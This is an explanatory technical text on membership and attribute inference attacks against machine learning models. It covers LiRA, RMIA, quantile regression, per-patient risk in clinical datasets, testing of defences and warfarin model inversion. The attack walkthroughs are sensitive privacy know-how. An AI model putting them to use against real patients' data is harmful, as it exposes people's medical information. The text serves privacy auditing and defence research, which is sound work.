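Here the likelihood ratio is exp([2.5² − 0.5²]/2) = e³, or about 20, so the observed score is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on Ms. K's record as if it did not. The attacker's confidence should also depend on how likely her membership was beforehand. If that probability was 50%, it is now about 95%, but if only one candidate in 100 is a member, it is about 17%.

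For an FPR of 0.1%, the tester sets the threshold so that only one "out" model in 1,000 would score higher. For a Gaussian, that is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a logit of 5.09. Ms. K's logit is 4.5, so the test classifies her record as a non-member. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold would be about 4.33 and the test would classify her record as a member.

If her record really was in the training data, the chance of catching it at the stricter threshold is the chance that a Gaussian with mean 4 exceeds 5.09, which is about 14%. In general,

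TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + |μ_in − μ_out|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Only the distance between the two means matters, measured in standard deviations. The AUC for this record is about 0.92, which sounds like near-certain exposure, yet at a strict FPR the attack would miss her six times out of seven.

### What LiRA found

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same models, using 256 shadow models.

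| Attack | CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Outlier test (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Per-record loss threshold (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
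| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Among the earlier attacks, the two with the lowest balanced accuracy were the best at confidently identifying members. Both use a separate standard for each record. The outlier test gives no prediction for most records, which greatly lowers its balanced accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's ingredients one at a time on CIFAR-10. Per-record thresholds raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0% to 1.7%, using the logit raised it to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. Training had used shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, so they submitted such copies to the model too, which raised the TPR to 8.4%. A single mirrored copy gave most of that last gain.

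The Gaussians let the tester estimate how rare a score is without having seen one like it. A test that counts how many "out" models score higher cannot reach an FPR below one divided by the number of models, so 256 shadow models are too few even for an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA can reach lower rates by extrapolating from the fitted Gaussians.

The results also weaken the link between leakage and overfitting. At low FPRs, CIFAR-10 models with 90% test accuracy were easier to attack than models with only 65% test accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in TPR.

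LiRA is still the standard that newer attacks have to meet. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls it the primary benchmark, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. Its main drawback is the amount of training it requires. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 of them took about 26 hours, but the same design is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

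### Training without the target record

An auditor who holds the whole dataset can train each shadow model on a random half of it and use the same models to test every record. An outside attacker has more work to do, because they must train new "in" models after learning which record to test. Carlini and colleagues call this the online attack. In their offline version, the attacker trains only "out" models, in advance, and estimates how often such a model would score as high as the target does. Ms. K's "out" scores follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so an "out" model would exceed the target's score of 4.5 only 0.6% of the time.

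The offline version cannot check whether a record's unusually high score is as high as training on that record would have made it. Carlini and colleagues found only a small loss from this, with a TPR at most 20% lower than the online attack's at an FPR of 0.1%. Later tests found a much larger loss. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code on CIFAR-10 models and measured a TPR of 1.4% offline and 3.4% online at an FPR of 0.01%. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured 3.3% offline and 10.3% online at an FPR of 0.1%. A low TPR from offline LiRA is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

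### Comparing a record with other records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues' robust membership inference attack (RMIA) needs far fewer shadow models because it also uses ordinary records from outside the training data.

1. The attacker divides the target model's confidence in the record's true class by the average confidence of the shadow models. Suppose the target gives Ms. K's diagnosis 95% and the shadow models average 40%. Her ratio is 2.4.
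2. The attacker computes the same ratio for thousands of reference records that the target did not train on. An easy X-ray with 99% from the target and 97% from the shadow models has a ratio of 1.02.
3. Ms. K's score is the share of reference records whose ratio she beats by at least a factor γ, which the attacker sets to 1 or slightly more.
4. If her score is above a threshold β, the verdict is "member".

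With γ = 1, the score is the record's percentile among non-members, so a threshold of 99.9% gives an expected FPR of 0.1%. In the offline version, none of the shadow models were trained on the record, so the attacker scales up their average to account for the effect of training on it.

The comparison with other records makes up for much of what a few shadow models cannot supply. These are Zarifzadeh and colleagues' TPRs on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.01%:

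| Number of shadow models | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA | Offline RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | not possible | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 127 | 1.4% | not tested | 4.2% |

With 254 models, half of them "in" models, online LiRA reached a TPR of 3.4% and online RMIA 4.3%. RMIA's AUC rises only from 70% with two models to 72% with 127, but its TPR at this FPR more than doubles. A tester who trains only one or two models will therefore estimate average leakage well but underestimate how many members an attack can confidently identify.

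RMIA also needs many queries, since the attacker has to submit all the reference records to the target. About 2,500 reference records, a tenth of the size of the training set, worked nearly as well as 25,000. RMIA also performed better on non-members unlike anything in the training data. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on non-member photographs from another collection, offline LiRA was not much better than guessing. Performance on such non-members matters for extraction attacks, which have to pick out a few real training records from a vast number of implausible candidates.

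Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is stronger when computation is plentiful. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA ahead even with 254 models, though on CIFAR-100 the difference in TPR (11.4% against 10.9%) was well within the variation between target models. Jebreel and colleagues cite later work in which LiRA, given more than about 128 models, found substantially more vulnerable records at an FPR of 0.1%. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) explains the pattern by showing that the two attacks are opposite ends of one family. LiRA estimates more about each record than RMIA does, which helps when there are many shadow models but makes it less steady when there are few. The practical rule is to match the complexity of the attack to the number of models the tester can train.

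Other work reduces the compute needed for each shadow model. Some researchers train shadow models to copy the target's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, though *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* notes that training still takes the most compute. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) shares components among shadow models through a mixture of experts, a network built from several sub-networks.

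### Predicting each record's threshold

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2023) describes an attack that needs no shadow models. The attacker collects records that the target model did not train on, submits them to the target, and notes each score. The attacker then trains a single model to predict, from a record's content, the score that only a small share α of comparable non-members would exceed. If the target's score on Ms. K's X-ray is above the predicted value, the attacker classifies the X-ray as a member.

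The prediction model learns this value by minimising the pinball loss. If the prediction is q and the actual score is s, the loss is (1 − α)(s − q) when the score is above the prediction and α(q − s) when it is below. With α = 0.1%, the loss for predicting too low is 999 times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the one that only 0.1% of scores exceed. Bertran and colleagues prove that the attack's overall FPR is then α. If the prediction model is flexible enough, the FPR is also α within chosen groups of records, such as X-rays of children.

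The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture or training method. Against an ImageNet model, the attack's precision at an FPR of 0.1% was 99.6%, compared with 98.7% for LiRA with eight shadow models. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these precisions imply TPRs of about 28% and 8%. On CIFAR-10, LiRA did better, with a precision of 94% compared with the attack's 64%. Bertran and colleagues suggest that 25,000 images were too few to learn good thresholds from. On tables of personal and census data, one prediction model did about as well as 16 to 64 shadow models.

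The attack also saves the most compute on big models. It took 16 GPU-hours on ImageNet and half an hour on CIFAR, or 128 and 4 hours including the search for good training settings. About 40 of Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models can be trained in four hours, so shadow models are practical and work better on small datasets. The ImageNet result also may not carry over to other models. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the attack on their own ImageNet models, its TPR was 0.06% at an FPR of 0.01%, the same as RMIA's with one shadow model and well below the 0.45% that RMIA reached with four.

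### When the shadow models do not match the target

All these attacks depend on the tester's estimate of how non-members score. With shadow models, the first possible source of error is their training data. Carlini and colleagues tested this with CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Overlap between the shadow models' training data and the target's made no difference. But when the target trained on the CIFAR-10 part and the shadow models on the ImageNet part, the TPR at low FPRs fell. The AUC rose, which they could not explain, so a tester looking only at the AUC would have concluded that the mismatch had helped the attack.

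A wrong guess about the architecture usually matters less. Against a published 34-layer ResNet image classifier, the TPR fell only from 5% to 4% when the shadow models had 18 or 50 layers. Bertran and colleagues also found that similar architectures were nearly interchangeable, but precision could drop sharply when the shadow models came from a different family. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, data augmentation (shifting, mirroring and masking training images) was the most important thing to guess correctly, while the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) hardly mattered. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) distinguishes attackers who know the target's architecture and training settings, only its architecture, or neither, and develops versions of LiRA for those with less knowledge.

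The tester's copy of the record also has to match the copy used in training. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, found that AUC dropped by 20% when they tested image classifiers on mirrored versions of the training photographs. A mirrored photograph is a non-member by the usual definition, so rejecting it is correct, but it shows the same person. Tao and Shokri therefore test whether the model trained on any record within a chosen range of the tester's copy.

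### Too few models and the wrong curve

When there are few shadow models, the weakest part of LiRA is its estimate of the standard deviation of a record's scores. If the tester estimates the standard deviation of Ms. K's "out" scores as 0.7 when it is really 1, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is 4.16 instead of 5.09, and the true FPR is about 1.5%, 15 times the intended rate.

Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA's performance fell quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models. Below that number, it was better to estimate a separate mean for each record but one standard deviation for all records. With 1,024 models, sharing the standard deviation was slightly worse, with a TPR of 7.9% against 8.4%. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* replaces the choice between shared and separate standard deviations with a Bayesian estimate called BaVarIA, which starts from a general expectation about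 the spread and relies more on the record's own data as the number of shadow models grows. Across 12 test settings and seven numbers of shadow models, it matched or improved on LiRA on average. In offline attacks, it did better in 10 of the 12 settings.

Training more models does not help if the scores are not Gaussian. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold usually lies beyond every score from 128 "out" models, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that the Neyman-Pearson guarantee holds only if the scores are Gaussian. They also found that LiRA can miss most of the leakage when applied to a language model's total loss, which ignores how neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

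The fitted curves can even turn high confidence into evidence of non-membership. Suppose that the "in" scores for a record have mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, and the "out" scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the target gives the record a logit of 7 (99.9% confidence), the score is six standard deviations from the "in" mean but only five from the "out" mean. The likelihood ratio is about 1/120, which the attack treats as strong evidence of non-membership. But higher confidence than expected is not good evidence that the model never saw the record.

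LiRA's standard version also discards information by using only the confidence in the true class. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses attackers who see the whole list of confidences, only the one for the true class, or only the set of classes above some cut-off. The attack is strongest with the whole list, so standard LiRA does not measure everything a black-box attacker could learn.

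### Drawing every model from one pool

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing a single dataset, as most tests do, exaggerates leakage. In the ideal version of LiRA, each shadow model trains on a fresh sample from the population. In practice, the tester has a fixed pool of records and trains each model on a random half of it. Any two models then share many of their training records, so their scores vary less than they would with fresh samples.

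If the variation comes entirely from the choice of training records, drawing N records from a pool of N₊ multiplies the variance by about 1 − N/N₊. Drawing half the pool halves the variance and shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41. The two means in Ms. K's example are 2 standard deviations apart, but they would appear to be 2.83 apart. The formula for the TPR would then give about 40% at an FPR of 0.1%, instead of the correct 14%.

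This example is an upper limit, because some of the variation comes from random choices in training, such as the initial weights, and reusing the pool does not reduce that part. Jälkö and colleagues propose two corrections. The simple one divides the observed variance by 1 − N/N₊. The other trains models on different fractions of the pool to separate the two sources of variation, then corrects only the part due to the choice of records. In tests on census records and medical images, uncorrected AUCs overstated leakage by more when models trained on a larger fraction of the pool. Both corrections reduced the error, although the simple one overcorrected on the census data at large fractions.

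A second problem arises when testers combine scores from many records into one ROC curve, as they usually do to reach low FPRs. A single threshold on the likelihood ratio gives different records different FPRs. At a threshold of 65, the FPR is 0.1% for Ms. K's record, about one in 700,000 for a record whose two means are 1 standard deviation apart, and about 0.2% for one whose means are 3 standard deviations apart. The combined FPR is only the average of the individual records' FPRs.

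A single threshold for all records suits an attacker who wants to make as many correct accusations as possible for a given number of false ones. But Jälkö and colleagues found that it overestimates the TPR of a typical record at the stated FPR. They correct this by subtracting each record's "out" mean from its score and dividing by its "out" standard deviation before combining records, so that every record has the same FPR at any threshold. With 64 shadow models, the corrected estimate closely tracked a reference value computed with 4,096.

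### LiRA against well-trained models

Jebreel and colleagues tested how much LiRA's success depends on how the target was trained. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models and attacked three kinds of CIFAR-10 model. The first reproduced the original set-up. The second had stronger regularisation and more augmentation. The third also used transfer learning, adapting a network already trained on ImageNet.

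| | Original set-up | Stronger regularisation | With transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | 71 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Precision if 1% of candidates are members | 95% | 67% | 49% |

Leakage fell twentyfold while accuracy rose. Carlini and colleagues had found that more accurate models were easier to attack, but they were comparing different architectures and sizes. The ratio of losses tracked LiRA's success much better than the accuracy gap did, and a developer can compute it without running an attack. Zhu and colleagues' theory is consistent with these results, since it predicts that attacks work better when a model is overconfident and worse when the answer is genuinely uncertain. Jebreel and colleagues tested transfer learning only for leakage of the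 images used for adaptation, not of the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining.

The last row of the table also reflects how the attacker sets the threshold. Most studies choose it using the target's own scores on records whose membership the tester already knows. An auditor can do that, but an outside attacker has to estimate the threshold from shadow models. When Jebreel and colleagues did this, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR averaged 0.002% on the original models. On the regularised models, it averaged 0.033% and varied enormously between targets, because the "in" and "out" scores overlapped more and a threshold from one model no longer suited another.

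They also repeated the whole attack 12 times on the original images, changing only the random choices in training. At an FPR of 0.001%, about half of the records flagged by either of two runs were flagged by both. Only 367 of the 4,833 records flagged at least once were flagged in all 12 runs. LiRA's ranking of the records was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. A tester looking for the records most in need of protection should therefore rank them by score and protect a generous share from the top, or combine several runs, instead of relying on one run's list at a strict threshold.

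## Measuring the risk to individual people

Ms. K would want to know how reliably an attacker could tell that her record was in the training data. Most membership tests run an attack on one target model and measure the share of its training records that the attack identifies, which doesn't measure the risk to her record in particular.

### Why one target model says little about one person

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show the problem with a deliberately absurd training algorithm. Applied to the hospital, it outputs 1 if Ms. K's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the other records. The output reveals her membership with certainty, but because she is one of 50,000 patients, exposing her adds only 0.002 percentage points to the TPR. Adding another 50,000 patients would halve that figure but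 leave Ms. K just as exposed.

Real models show a milder version of this. When Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 classifiers, its TPR across all images was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. They then calculated a separate TPR for each image, using 20,000 models that were each trained on a random half of the images. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9% at the same FPR.

The second calculation counts false positives across models instead of people. For Ms. K, an FPR of 0.1% means the attack wrongly flags her in one of every 1,000 models trained without her record. A single model gives only one score for her X-ray, so a tester can't tell whether her record reliably produces high scores or this model gave her one by chance.

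### Estimating the risk to one record

To estimate a record's risk, a tester compares its scores in many "in" and "out" models, as LiRA does, but treats these models as the targets. Counting errors directly at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of models. Knolle and colleagues use 200, about 100 of each kind for every record, because they adopt LiRA's assumption that the logits follow a Gaussian. The record's AUC is then

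AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

The difference between a random "in" score and a random "out" score is also Gaussian, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out². The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero. Ms. K's "in" and "out" scores have means of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, so her AUC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. With 100 models of each kind, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.02 for her record and 0.04 for a record that doesn't leak.

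A record's AUC doesn't average over people, but it still averages over all FPRs. Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect attack success. If the "in" and "out" scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.95 means a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%, but only 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues measured a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1% on their worst image. Under the same assumptions, this would require means 6.2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of almost exactly 1. Jälkö and colleagues consider the record's AUC a good measure of overall risk but warn that it may miss low-probability leaks.

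*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes a score that takes less computation and approximates how a record's loss would change if the model had trained without it. The score's rankings matched those of the strongest shadow-model attacks.

### From records to patients

Patients often contribute several records, and identifying one record as training data is enough to reveal that the patient is a member. Knolle and colleagues therefore give each patient the highest AUC among their records. They also assign whole patients to the training halves, so that each model trains on all of a patient's records or none. When they first assigned records individually, they underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records. An "out" model for one of Ms. K's X-rays would often have trained on her other X-rays, so it would behave more like an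 "in" model.

Suppose Ms. K's five X-rays have AUCs of 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.92, which average 0.65. The maximum, 0.92, is the right figure if the attacker obtains her most exposed X-ray, but it overstates the risk if the attacker has only one of the others. Estimation error also tends to inflate the maximum. If a patient had ten records that didn't leak at all, and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.56. This error is too small to explain scores above 0.95.

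The maximum can also understate the risk, because an attacker with several records can combine the evidence. If each of the five X-rays had an AUC of 0.70 and their scores were independent, the combined AUC would be about 0.88.

### Which models to compare

A record's AUC also depends on what varies between the models. Knolle and colleagues draw all their training sets from one pool, so their models vary too little. Jälkö and colleagues' correction for this would lower Ms. K's AUC from 0.92 to 0.84 at most, and an AUC of 0.95 to 0.88.

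Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, argue that a test of the risk to one record should keep the rest of the training data fixed. A hospital releases a model trained on one particular dataset, and a patient who is unusual in that dataset may not stand out in another sample. They therefore train half of their models on the actual dataset and half on a copy in which another record replaces the one being tested. Otherwise, only the random initial weights vary. In one experiment, they attacked a program that generates synthetic census records from 1,000 real ones. Of the records for which the attack's AUC was above 0.8 in this test, 94% fell below that level when the training data varied. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 10,000 images, the figure was 40%.

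The two criticisms assume different attackers. An attacker who knows nothing about the other patients faces all the variation that Jälkö and colleagues want to restore, while one who knows every other record faces only the randomness of training. Differential privacy is meant to withstand the second attacker. When Guépin and colleagues designed an attack that used knowledge of every other record, the mean AUC on the fixed dataset rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Knolle and colleagues' scores fall between the two cases.

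### Seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Eye disease |
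| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or non-tumour |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

The main models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting. Across all records, LiRA performed close to random guessing, even at a false positive rate of one in 10,000. Yet every dataset contained a small group of patients with much higher AUCs, some close to 1.

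The risk rose sharply when they trained larger models on the skin images.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger residual network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

On 16,523 images, this is a rise from none to about 1,600. Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise to model capacity, but the last and largest jump came from giving the same type of network larger images. They also trained every model with settings tuned for the smallest one. This may have added to the leakage, since Jebreel and colleagues reduced leakage by adapting a large pretrained network with strong regularisation. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so "1 in 10" refers to images rather than patients.

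Larger models also diagnosed skin conditions more accurately, so the hospital would face a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. On the CheXpert X-rays, the number of highly exposed patients rose too, although the overall risk was lower. The vision transformers were less accurate there than the residual networks, so patients would have faced more risk and received less accurate diagnoses.

### Who faces the highest risk

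Knolle and colleagues then took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole dataset. In the emergency data, records of patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common among the riskiest records than in the whole dataset. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and those of patients with cancer 18% more common. If a group made up 10% of the dataset, a 126% increase would mean it made up 22.6% of the riskiest records.

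In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the riskiest records as in the whole dataset. The models were trained only to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings. Images of extremely dense breasts were also over-represented, by 755%.

Small groups are probably at greater risk because the training data contains fewer records like theirs. Most of the large excesses were in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset, but the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate. The riskiest 1% is defined relative to the other records, so a group can be over-represented in it even where the absolute risk is modest. The significance tests also make the differences look more certain than they are, because they treat records as independent even though women in the mammography data contributed an average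 of more than 18 images each.

### What the attacker needs to know

These patient scores come from researchers who could train 200 models on the real data. To test a more realistic attacker, Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with one reference model, downloaded from the same software library and trained on a third dataset. The attack needed no training and no specialised hardware. Its AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

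In this test, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. A model may be more confident on X-rays from its own hospital's machines even if it hasn't memorised any of them, so part of the score may reflect the hospital instead of the individual record. Knolle and colleagues accept that the results aren't comparable with the standard test, but point out that a real attacker would also face such differences. The experiment shows that an attack that takes little computation can beat guessing on average, but not that it can identify particular patients almost perfectly.

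The attacker must also have the patient's data. Knolle and colleagues hid most of the fields in the emergency records, leaving 20 of 64, including age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. Some patients still had high AUCs, as did some when only one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram was left.

The standard form of the attack also uses the model's confidence in the correct answer, so the attacker must know that answer. For the cancer immunotherapy model, the answer is how well the treatment worked for a patient, and anyone who knows that already knows about the cancer. An attacker who didn't know the outcome would have to guess it, and these experiments don't show how well that would work. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* counts a membership attack as disclosing something only if, among other conditions, the attacker could plausibly have the knowledge it requires.

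*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) raises a more basic objection. If members and non-members all come from a population of lung cancer patients, a successful membership test shows only that someone was randomly selected from people already known to have lung cancer. This is a strong objection to using an average score as a measure of harm. It is weaker for a single record, because the record's "out" scores show how models behave without it, whatever the reason for its absence. However, an audit of cancer patients' records doesn't show how often the attack would wrongly flag healthy people.

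### What differential privacy changed

Knolle and colleagues also trained electrocardiogram and mammography models with a variant of DP-SGD at several values of ε. The patients' AUCs fell as ε decreased. A guarantee with ε = 1 and a negligible δ limits the AUC for one record to e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, and the researchers calculated the corresponding limit for their own training procedure. At ε = 1, some patients' AUCs exceeded that limit.

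This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covered single records and the test added or removed all of a patient's records together. Some of the excess may also be estimation error. Among 20,000 records with no leakage, the highest estimated AUC would be about 0.66 by chance. Knolle and colleagues recommend calculating the guarantee per patient. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

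### Testing defences on the right records

Private training can reduce accuracy, so researchers have proposed defences that are meant to resist known attacks but have no mathematical guarantee. Aerni and colleagues re-tested five of them on CIFAR-10 and found that researchers had usually tested the defences on the wrong records, and sometimes with the wrong attacks.

Testing every image separately takes thousands of models, so they used 500 canaries designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real record. They trained 64 models per defence, adding each canary to the training data of a random half. Their default canaries were images with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising. On undefended models, these canaries closely matched the most exposed real image. Using the 500 most exposed real images would have given a TPR of only 63%, since exposure falls quickly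 after the first few.

The attack also had to suit the defence. One defence, HAMP, returns random confidence scores that preserve only the order of the classes. LiRA's true positive rate against it was 2.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues nearly tripled that true positive rate by instead submitting 18 altered copies of each image and recording which ones the model classified correctly.

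SELENA, another defence, trains several teacher models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns each record's label from teachers that didn't train on that record. Its designers proved that querying a record reveals nothing about its membership, but the proof ignores similar records. If a mislabelled record has a near-duplicate in the training data, the final model can learn the wrong label through the duplicate. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and adding near-duplicates of them raised it to 52.7%.

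A method that trains its final model only on synthetic images looked like one of the most private in the usual test, but the attack's TPR on mislabelled canaries was 72.2%, the second worst result among the five defences. RelaxLoss, a fourth defence, which keeps the training loss from falling too low, also failed on mislabelled canaries. These canaries didn't work against the remaining defence, which learns mainly from unlabelled images, so Aerni and colleagues used unusual photographs from ImageNet instead. Their attack measured how similarly the model represented two altered copies of each photograph, and it reached a TPR of up to 65% with access to the model's internals.

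Aerni and colleagues then compared the defences with DP-SGD tuned for accuracy instead of a strong privacy guarantee. Earlier studies had compared these defences with private models that were less than 80% accurate. Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD models were 88% and 91% accurate, with proven ε values above 3,000 and 100 million respectively, which guarantee practically nothing. Even so, the 88% model leaked about a tenth as much as the best of the five defences. Defences about as accurate as the 91% model had at least 5.5 times its TPR. At about 92% accuracy, DP-SGD stopped giving reasonable protection too.

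The evidence for DP-SGD's advantage at these settings comes from attacks, as it does for the other defences, so a better attack could reduce that advantage. The results also come from one image dataset. In a hospital dataset with carefully checked diagnoses, mislabelled canaries might be more exposed than any real patient.

### Removing the most exposed records

If the hospital removed its few most exposed records and retrained, other records that had been safe could become exposed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this effect on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models to score the 50,000 images, removed the 5,000 most exposed and repeated the process on the rest. At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA's TPR on the full dataset was 1.5%. On the 45,000 remaining images, it was 0.1% before the removal and 0.6% after retraining.

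Noisy scores don't explain the result, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset doesn't explain it either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged. The researchers also tested whether removing memorised images had freed capacity to memorise others, but filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 didn't restore the protection.

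This is probably because similar records hide each other. For ten images that became much more exposed, removing the 25 most influential training images produced more than half of the increase. In one case, removing ten images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. The effect was much weaker for randomly chosen images.

A patient's measured risk therefore holds only for the dataset in the audit. If other patients withdraw their X-rays and the hospital retrains its model without them, Ms. K's risk may rise even though her own record is unchanged. An attacker could cause this deliberately by requesting the deletion of the records that make hers harder to detect.

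## Testing whether a model reveals hidden attributes

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker guesses an unknown field in a record, such as a genetic marker or HIV status. This can work because the model's output depends on that field, so some values fit the attacker's other information better than others.

### Running a dosing model backwards

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced this attack in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* and called it model inversion. They studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A research consortium had published a method for predicting the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. Fredrikson and colleagues used this method to train a model on 2,644 of the consortium's patients, then tried to recover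 the patients' genes from their doses.

The attacker knows the patient's actual dose, some of the other fields, the frequency of each genotype and the model's typical error, which researchers often publish. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker fills the gap with each possible value in turn and runs each completed record through the model.
2. For each value, the attacker works out how probable the patient's actual dose is, given the model's prediction and its typical error.
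3. The attacker multiplies that probability by the value's frequency in the population (its base rate).
4. The attacker guesses the value with the highest product.

In this invented example, Ms. K takes 24 mg of warfarin a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. "Fit" is the height of the curve at her actual dose, relative to its peak.

| VKORC1 genotype | Base rate | Predicted dose | Fit | Base rate × fit | Share of total |
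|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.08 | 0.03 | 5% |
| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 39% |
| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | 0.97 | 0.29 | 55% |

The attacker guesses A/A, which was the least likely genotype before the attack. If other fields are missing too, the attacker tries every combination of their values and adds up the products for each genotype.

On the real data, always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right 36% of the time, and the attack was right up to 58% of the time. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, where 75% of patients have the most common genotype, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing that genotype.

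### Comparing members with non-members

VKORC1 affects how much warfarin a person needs, so any good dosing model links the gene to the dose, even for people who never took part in the study. To find out how much of the 58% accuracy came from the participants' own records, Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the attack on 853 patients outside the training data. It was about 3 percentage points less accurate on them, so about 19 of the 22 points that the attacker gained over guessing did not depend on the patient's record being in the training data.

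Yeom and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called attribute advantage:

attribute advantage = Pr[correct guess | member] − Pr[correct guess | non-member].

If an attacker guesses HIV status correctly for 75% of members and 74% of non-members, the attribute advantage is one percentage point. If the attacker would have been right only 60% of the time without the model, access to it raises accuracy by 15 points for members such as Ms. K, but 14 of those points would remain even if the hospital had left her record out of the training data.

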